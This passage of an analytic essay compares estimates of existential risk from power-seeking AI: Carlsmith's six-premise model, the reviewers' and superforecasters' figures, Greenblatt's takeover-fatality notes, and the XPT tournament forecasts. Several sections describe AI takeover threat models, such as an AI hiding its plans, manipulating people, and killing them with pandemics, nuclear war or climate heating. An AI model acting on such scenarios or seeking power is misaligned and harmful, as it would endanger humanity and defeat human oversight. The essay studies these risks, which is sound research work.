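| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Major damage: some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
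| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He puts incentives at 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many tasks. The other 20% is mostly for a future in which collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.

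The alignment premise is that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good performance, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that the systems acquire. Carlsmith therefore expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and testing, regulation and fear of liability should keep many doubtful systems out of use. He gave the premise a 40% probability.

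If dangerous systems are easier to build and tempting to use, he thinks the less careful developers will probably use them, so he gave major damage 65%. His main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents should come first and serve as warnings. He gave disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

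For the last premise, Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He leaves a 5% chance that AI systems take power and then create a good world. He admits he had not thought about this premise very much.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that bypass one of the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reasons there. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), found no published change to the premises that would account for the increase. One possible reason appears in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), a written exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI. Carlsmith told Soares he was considering a new number for disempowerment, to reflect a closer link between a trillion dollars of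 damage and people losing control completely. Raising the disempowerment premise from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the product to 10.3%.

Much smaller changes have the same effect if they are spread over all six premises.

| Premise changed | 10 points lower | 10 points higher | Taken as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
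| Major damage | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe (can rise only 5 points) | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| All six | 1.6% | 12.7% | 100% |

Changing one premise by ten points moves the product by at most 1.3 points, but lowering all six gives 1.6% and raising all six gives 12.7%. Few people could say whether they believe 40% or 50% on a question like alignment difficulty, and someone in a gloomy mood will probably give higher probabilities for every premise. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

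Carlsmith's estimates are also dated, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. A reader who now regards feasibility and incentives as certain would get 9.9% by multiplying his other four numbers.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers assessed the argument. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the claims were imprecisely defined and asked only for rough probabilities. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises.

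| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
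| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is about three million times the lowest, mostly because of Thorstad's answers. His are 400 times lower than Carlsmith's on alignment difficulty and 80 times lower on disempowerment, a combined factor of 32,000. Without him, the estimates still range from 0.4% to 65%.

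The other eight reviewers also differ most on those two premises. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the product into a sum, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in their products. Feasibility accounts for a fifth, and incentives for almost none. With only eight people, this is a rough guide, but the main disputes seem to be over how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and whether people could regain control after a disaster.

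Reviewers can reach similar totals from opposite views, and a survey that collected only totals would miss the disagreement. Wallace, who gave numbers for only the first five premises, reached 2%, the same as the anonymous reviewer in the table. But he gave 10% to feasibility by 2070 and 95% to major damage, whereas the anonymous reviewer gave 90% and 10%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's would imply 2.5%.

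### The superforecasters' answers

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters how likely the same premises were. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. They could update their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

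| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Major damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises in each column gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe, with
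Carlsmith's numbers implying a 38% chance and the superforecasters' a 2% chance.

Most of that gap comes from the superforecasters' confidence that people would stop a misbehaving AI before it took over. Part of it comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics, where he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. If they had given that premise 95%, as he did, the product of their medians would still be only 0.5%.

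With the superforecasters' own 40% for the last premise, their medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated overall estimate. The two numbers need not match, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, if one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%, the median for each premise is 10%, and the medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own numbers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying published medians is therefore as unsafe as multiplying published averages.

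The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith questions whether the two definitions differ enough to explain the gap. The superforecasters also estimated a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrives by 2070, will escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these answers imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by that route, compared with the 1% they gave for the six-premise version, which has an earlier deadline.

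Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares, who put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more, thinks Carlsmith's method pushes the answer down because people who want to seem reasonable about an uncertain premise often choose a probability near 50%. Multiplying three such probabilities gives about 12.5%, and multiplying six gives about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and points out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two numbers.

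The probability that all six premises are true equals the product of the six conditional probabilities. But each one has to be conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which those premises have come true.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. If it is careless, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is careful, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately gives each one 50% and gets 1.6%. The right answer is

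$$0.5 \times 0.9^6 + 0.5 \times 0.1^6 = 26.6\%$$

If the first step happens, civilisation is probably careless, so the second step has an 82% chance of happening. If the first five steps happen, the sixth has an almost 90% chance.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about another layered model of AI risk. It argues that even someone with no reason to favour one answer over another should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

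Carlsmith anticipated much of the objection, warning in the report that people may fail to condition properly, avoid very high probabilities, and overlook catastrophes that could happen even if a premise were false. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he already knew his six-premise answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

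Carlsmith also rephrased the premises as statements that things will go well. Soares replied that this leaves the structure unchanged, since catastrophe still requires all six things to go wrong, so one going right is enough for survival. He suggested also trying an argument in which survival has several requirements, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. If they had a 50% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, the total chance of survival would be 61%, so the result of this version also depends heavily on how the argument is structured.

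Eli Lifland, one of the nine reviewers in the table, makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks Carlsmith's focus on avoiding catastrophe may bias estimates downwards, and would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith's main defence is that some stories do have many separate parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, it makes sense to estimate the probability of each part, given the earlier ones, and multiply. The skill is dividing an argument where its uncertainties are actually separate. He thinks the AI argument has at least two such parts, and that three is close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail to make it safe. He also doubts that most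 of the risk comes from takeovers that bypass his premises.

However, major damage may be a poor place to divide the argument. An AI might gain power through manipulation and legal business deals without first causing a trillion dollars of visible damage. Soares also thinks that few systems could cause that much damage but be unable to kill everyone.

Some people have estimated the risk both ways, which gives a rough measure of the bias. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented. Their pooled answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%, but their pooled direct estimate of the total was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo gave premises that multiply to 44% but an overall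 estimate of 65%. Soares got 69% from six quick guesses and 77% from three.

In all four comparisons, the longer calculation gives an estimate a tenth to a third lower. This supports the objection, though respondents may have adjusted their direct answers to match their steps, which would hide some of the bias. Even so, a bias of this size would explain very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, which comes mainly from disagreement about the premises.

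### Ranges in place of single numbers

Bates, whose background is in health economics, ran the survey to see what happens when an analyst uses a range of probabilities for each premise. His model picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes a product tiny, and the other answers can't raise it because no probability exceeds 100%.

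Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the products' odds. He presented the products as the levels of risk in the different worlds we might be living in. On that reading, the overall probability of catastrophe must be higher than 1.6%, because 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. Readers of the essay argued that the headline should have been the plain mean of the products, 9.65%. The geometric mean of odds may be a sensible way to pool forecasters' opinions, as some defenders of the essay replied, but it is the wrong way to average over possible worlds.

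Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations when estimates suggest there should be many. The method suits that question because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know how likely it is that there are no other civilisations. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that humans are alone. With AI, by contrast, the average of the possible risks is the probability people want to know.

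Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any average. A government might give up much of the economic benefit of AI in a high-risk world but take only light precautions in a low-risk one, so finding out which world this is would be valuable. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but his simulation can't show how likely each kind of world is, because it treats identical answers the same even when they reflect different beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 50% and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both answer 50%.

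The 1.6% estimate also depends on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the most extreme responses at a reader's suggestion.

Bates expected better numbers from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, which released an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in 2023. Users can enter their own probabilities or the reviewers', and can widen the range around each premise. When the modellers started from Carlsmith's numbers and widened all six ranges, the median product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, so greater uncertainty made catastrophe look less likely. But the mean hardly moved, because widening the ranges doesn't change the mean product when the premises are unrelated. The fall in the median also depends on how the analyst frames the argument. If it were framed as six things that must go right for survival, widening the ranges would lower the median chance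 of survival instead.

Both the project's model and Bates's simulation treat the premises as unrelated, although Bates warned that his method was very sensitive to this assumption. The reviewers' answers suggest that the assumption is wrong. Kokotajlo gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel never give a higher one. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together and averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Mixing the reviewers' answers at random, as Bates did with his respondents, gives an average of half that, 5.6%. Multiplying separate averages lowered the result for the three invented experts in the same way.

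### What is missing for a death toll

All these results are probabilities of catastrophe, so, like the answers to the 2023 survey, they can't be turned into a death toll without assuming how many people would die. Carlsmith's last premise doesn't provide that number, since it concerns the value of humanity's future. To estimate deaths, it makes more sense to leave that premise out and multiply the probability of disempowerment, 5.4% on his original numbers, by the number of people who would die. With today's population, that gives 443 million expected deaths if everyone would die, 44 million if a tenth would, and none if everyone would survive.

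This still leaves out disasters that people manage to stop. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is an 8.1% chance that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage without disempowering humanity. In his exchange with Soares, he imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regain control. If every such disaster killed 50 million people, these disasters would add about 4 million expected deaths.

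## How many people would die if AI systems took control

Carlsmith's premises do not specify what share of people would die if humanity lost power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, tried to estimate this share in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025). He guessed that if AI took over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction.

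Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. But he gave separate numbers for each cause of death, so others could dispute them one at a time, and many did.

Greenblatt defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He excludes cases in which people hand over power in deals that the AI systems mostly honour. His definition of death is wider than usual. It includes altering people against their will until they are very different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It also includes copying someone's brain into a computer, unless the person would be fine with this after thinking it over. Some of the 50% could therefore still be alive in the ordinary sense, though he doubts that these cases affect his numbers much.

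### Three causes of death

People might die in the takeover itself. An AI that people could still stop has a reason to kill them, perhaps with an engineered pandemic, and failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many more. But an AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks the share of people killed during a takeover could be anything from almost none to a majority.

A larger number might die afterwards, as a side effect of industrial growth. AI systems that expanded quickly could boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some reason to keep people alive.

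The remaining possibility is that an AI actively wants to kill or alter people. Humans feature so heavily in AI training that a system might develop strange preferences about them. He considers this unlikely.

| Cause | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself (if industrial growth does not cause extinction) | not given | 5% | 25% |
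| Deliberate killing | 8% | 4% | not given |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the total to 51%. The 35% fits his other guesses, which give about 36% if the causes are independent.

### The cost of sparing people

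Greenblatt argues that people could survive because AI systems would lose very little by keeping them alive. He thinks doing so would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. During a delay, the expansion of the universe would move some distant galaxies out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use. The AI systems might still destroy the natural world and keep people in shelters.

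Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough for an AI to spare people. It might care about them slightly, or it might expect someone else to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt's possible sources of such a reward include aliens that the AI meets later and partners in acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

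He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a weak motive to spare people. He first puts the chance that this motive would not be enough at 20%, because the AI systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, be racing one another, or never act on something so unimportant to them. He then lowers the 20% to 15% because the motive might be strong. The chance that people are spared is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of them. He lowers this to 25% because some AI systems might not want to grow fast.

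This result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a weak motive of either kind. Replacing the 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, raises the chance of mass death from industrial growth from 28% to 89%.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader argued that an AI might not keep people alive even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe might still include an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might always find a better use for the resources.

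Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources however rich one becomes. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this is a human trait and that there is little reason to expect it in a superintelligence. The fact that sparing people would take few resources can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about whether an AI would judge a sacrifice by how small a share of its resources it takes.

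Trade has a similar weakness. The highest bidder might want frozen copies of people, or a well-kept zoo, and not care whether humans live as they wish. Greenblatt would be surprised if the winning bidder wanted something that people consider as bad as death.

He became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion. He raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If both figures refer to industrial growth and his other guesses stay the same, the expected share killed rises from about 50% to about 57%. He also put the chance that AI systems would themselves care enough to spare people at 35% in one reply and roughly 50% in another.

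Readers also questioned Greenblatt's figure for deaths during the takeover. He had been moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. But coup leaders need people to govern, and those who rely on exports have to worry about sanctions. An AI with its own robots would have neither reason to hold back. Greenblatt's better argument is that early mass killing would provoke a response dangerous to the AI, while an AI that gained power gradually might have no need to kill by the time it took control. That argument applies only if the AI can safely wait. One reader feared that several rival AI systems would each rush to strike first, perhaps by starting a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

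### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John-Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt's estimate and expects an AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, 2026). He argues that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He adds that societies tend to withstand attacks until their defences fail, after which deaths rise sharply, as they do when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly compare its options by how many galaxies it would lose, since today's models often misbehave in ways that look irrational.

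Levin compares an AI takeover to an airliner accident. Most airliner accidents kill no one, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only half the passengers. Levin thinks equally few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would result in half of humanity dying.

He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he gets expected fatalities of about 89% given a takeover. That figure is right if "takeover" means only the cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average:

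$$\frac{0.29 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.29 + 0.08} = 0.89$$

This leaves out any takeover that kills almost no one, which Greenblatt's definition would include. Suppose such takeovers made up 13 of Levin's remaining 63 percentage points. The chance of takeover would then be 50%, and expected fatalities given a takeover would fall to 66%. Some of the gap between the 50% and 89% fatality estimates may come from the difference in definitions.

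Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky go further than Levin. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount" and that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. In Greenblatt's calculation, this would replace the 85% with a number close to zero. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like modern methods.

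Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. A review of the book in Lawfare instead questions whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, one of three issues it says the book leaves open. A reader could share that doubt and still accept that a successful takeover would kill everyone.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Levin's comparison has an obvious weakness because people, unlike the passengers of an airliner, are spread across the planet. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks this makes humanity very hard to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how an AI could cause extinction using nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

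They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the climate looked more feasible. A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

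Vermeer thinks none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep going after society collapsed.

This is a good argument against assuming that any large disaster would cause extinction, but it has much less effect on an estimate of expected deaths. The disease that leaves 820,000 survivors still kills 99.99% of humanity, so its death toll is almost the same as extinction's. Vermeer's team also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not how likely it was to try, and his article gives no probability that could replace Greenblatt's 25%.

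A takeover would also remove some of the obstacles to causing extinction. An AI with effectively all power would already control the factories and would have little need to hide. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, similarly argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control with few deaths and then cause extinction by any means and over any period. As an example of taking control with few deaths, it cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender.

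At the same ratio, an AI could take over the world by killing about a million people. But far more people died in the Netherlands after the surrender than in the bombing that caused it, because the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 Dutch Jews. The example therefore supports low estimates of deaths during a takeover as much as it supports fears about what comes later.

### Multiplying by the chance of a takeover

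Expected deaths also depend on how likely a takeover is. In a 2026 forum reply, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. The expected deaths below combine that estimate with each of the three views of the death toll, using a population of 8.2 billion.

| View of deaths given a takeover | Share killed | Expected deaths at a 35% chance of takeover |
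|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 50% | 1.4 billion |
| Levin | 89% | 2.6 billion |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, taken as certain | 100% | 2.9 billion |

The first result comes closest to one person's opinion, because Shlegeris said in the same reply that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes. The others combine the beliefs of people who disagree. Soares, for instance, put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more. If everyone died in those cases, his estimate would imply at least 6.3 billion expected deaths, over twice the figure in the table. Levin's own numbers imply that 33% of humanity, or 2.7 billion people, would die. That is close to the table's 2.6 billion only because his 37% happens to be near Shlegeris's 35%. The two percentages describe different events, and Levin's has no date.

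The 1.4 billion also includes deaths that could come more than ten years from now, because Shlegeris's deadline applies only to the takeover. Greenblatt told a questioner that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years of a takeover, but he counts extinction if it happens within 300 years. An extinction that late, perhaps after generations of decline, might kill nobody alive today, but his total treats every extinction as the death of everyone now living. If 5 of his 25 percentage points were for such late extinctions, the expected share killed would fall by up to 5 points, and the 1.4 billion by up to about 140 million.

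The share of people killed may also depend on when the takeover happens. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill more people, because they would have a harder time winning without doing so. If a takeover in the next ten years would involve weaker systems than a later one, his general figure of 50% could be too low for the earlier takeover.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

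This question specifies a date, unlike the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but it also combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought that if people lost power, extinction was also quite likely. If both had answered 25%, the first would expect fewer than 820 million deaths from extinction, while the second might expect up to 2.05 billion. The group's mean answer is compatible with anything from zero to 2.8 billion expected deaths.

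The low end would fit the future that policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), in which people gradually lose agency as AI comes to shape every option they choose from. He thinks this might feel like a convenience or a relief, with no clear moment at which people lose control.

The respondents also differed over what disempowerment means. Some would not use the word for a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent's probability came mostly from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

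The survey is better evidence of what this community believes than of the risk itself. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and estimated that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular community but said attendees still held a wide range of views.

### Separate probabilities for takeover and mass death

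Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, avoided this ambiguity in 2023 by publishing separate probabilities. His estimates of deaths cover only those within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
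| Humanity irreversibly damages its future, with or without mass death | 46% |

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most people die if there is a takeover. This is approximate because Christiano did not give the takeover figure a strict deadline, though he thought nearly all of that risk fell within the same ten years. The result is close to Greenblatt's, but the two estimates are not independent evidence. Like Greenblatt, Christiano expected survivors mainly because AI systems might care about people a small amount.

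He warned readers not to defer to the numbers and said they had "0.5 significant figures", because he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. The numbers are also out of date, since by November 2026 he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years.

The list is still useful because it separates deaths from other bad outcomes. Christiano said that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die. His two routes to mass death add up to 20%, so he expected about 1.6 billion deaths. Misreading his 46% as the chance that everyone dies would give 3.8 billion. On his numbers, about 740 million of the 1.6 billion deaths would happen without a takeover, so an estimate like Greenblatt's, which assumes a takeover, leaves them out.

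## A forecasting tournament and a test of why its groups disagreed

The estimates from Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano were each one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected judgements from 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October and covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. Superforecasters and experts on the various risks took part, and they were rewarded for persuading one another as well as for being right. The questions about catastrophe and extinction specified both a death toll and a date.

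The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12%. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates. In 2023 the institute spent two months with 22 people trying to find out why they disagreed. In 2025 it scored the tournament's first short-run forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

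### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Two of the organisers, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for such questions. In their own tournament, the institute therefore also gave prizes for good reasoning and rewarded good guesses about what other people would say. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they worked with teammates. Each team summarised its members' main arguments.

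For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own probability and predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. Those who predicted the others most accurately scored highest. If the others weigh the evidence carefully, anyone who wants to predict their answers has a reason to do the same.

The method also rewards people for predicting a shared mistake. If everyone else believes the risk is 10% when it is really 1%, whoever predicts 10% scores highest. Forecasters' own probabilities do not affect their reciprocal scores, so they lose no points for estimating those probabilities carelessly.

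The choice of whom to trust has a large effect on the death estimates, because the people with the highest reciprocal scores gave much lower risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | Whole group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the top scorers would cut the experts' expected deaths from extinction to about a twelfth, but the top fifth of the AI experts is only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know how their colleagues think. Some evidence links high reciprocal scores to accuracy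 on short-range questions, but nobody has shown this for long-range ones.

### What the two groups forecast

Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
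| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100. This suggests that part of the disagreement was over how soon AI would become dangerous.

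Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. The ratio of the two medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that they expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. The experts' figure for AI was one in four. Both groups thus thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, unlike the participants in the 2008 Oxford survey, who gave the same probability for a billion deaths as for extinction.

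The teams' written arguments help explain this. Some forecasters thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI could use biological weapons, nuclear weapons or technology nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

Participants who gave AI risk a low probability could still treat it as a priority. When the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

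*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### The forecasts as expected deaths

The essay *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts the superforecasters' medians into expected deaths as a step towards putting a money value on preventing them. The author multiplied each probability by the share of people killed and by the projected world population at the end of the period, about 10.3 billion for 2100.

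| Expected deaths | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 90,000 | 7.1 million | 22.0 million |
| AI extinction | 10,000 | 2.9 million | 39.3 million |

The author had not checked the calculations, but the results for 2100 are easy to reproduce. The catastrophe category should include extinction, yet it has fewer expected deaths because the author assumed every catastrophe would kill exactly 10% of people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. That gives 2.13% × 10% × 10.3 billion, or 22 million deaths. Extinction kills everyone, so its figure is 0.38% × 10.3 billion, or 39 million. The essay warns that the catastrophe figure is a lower bound.

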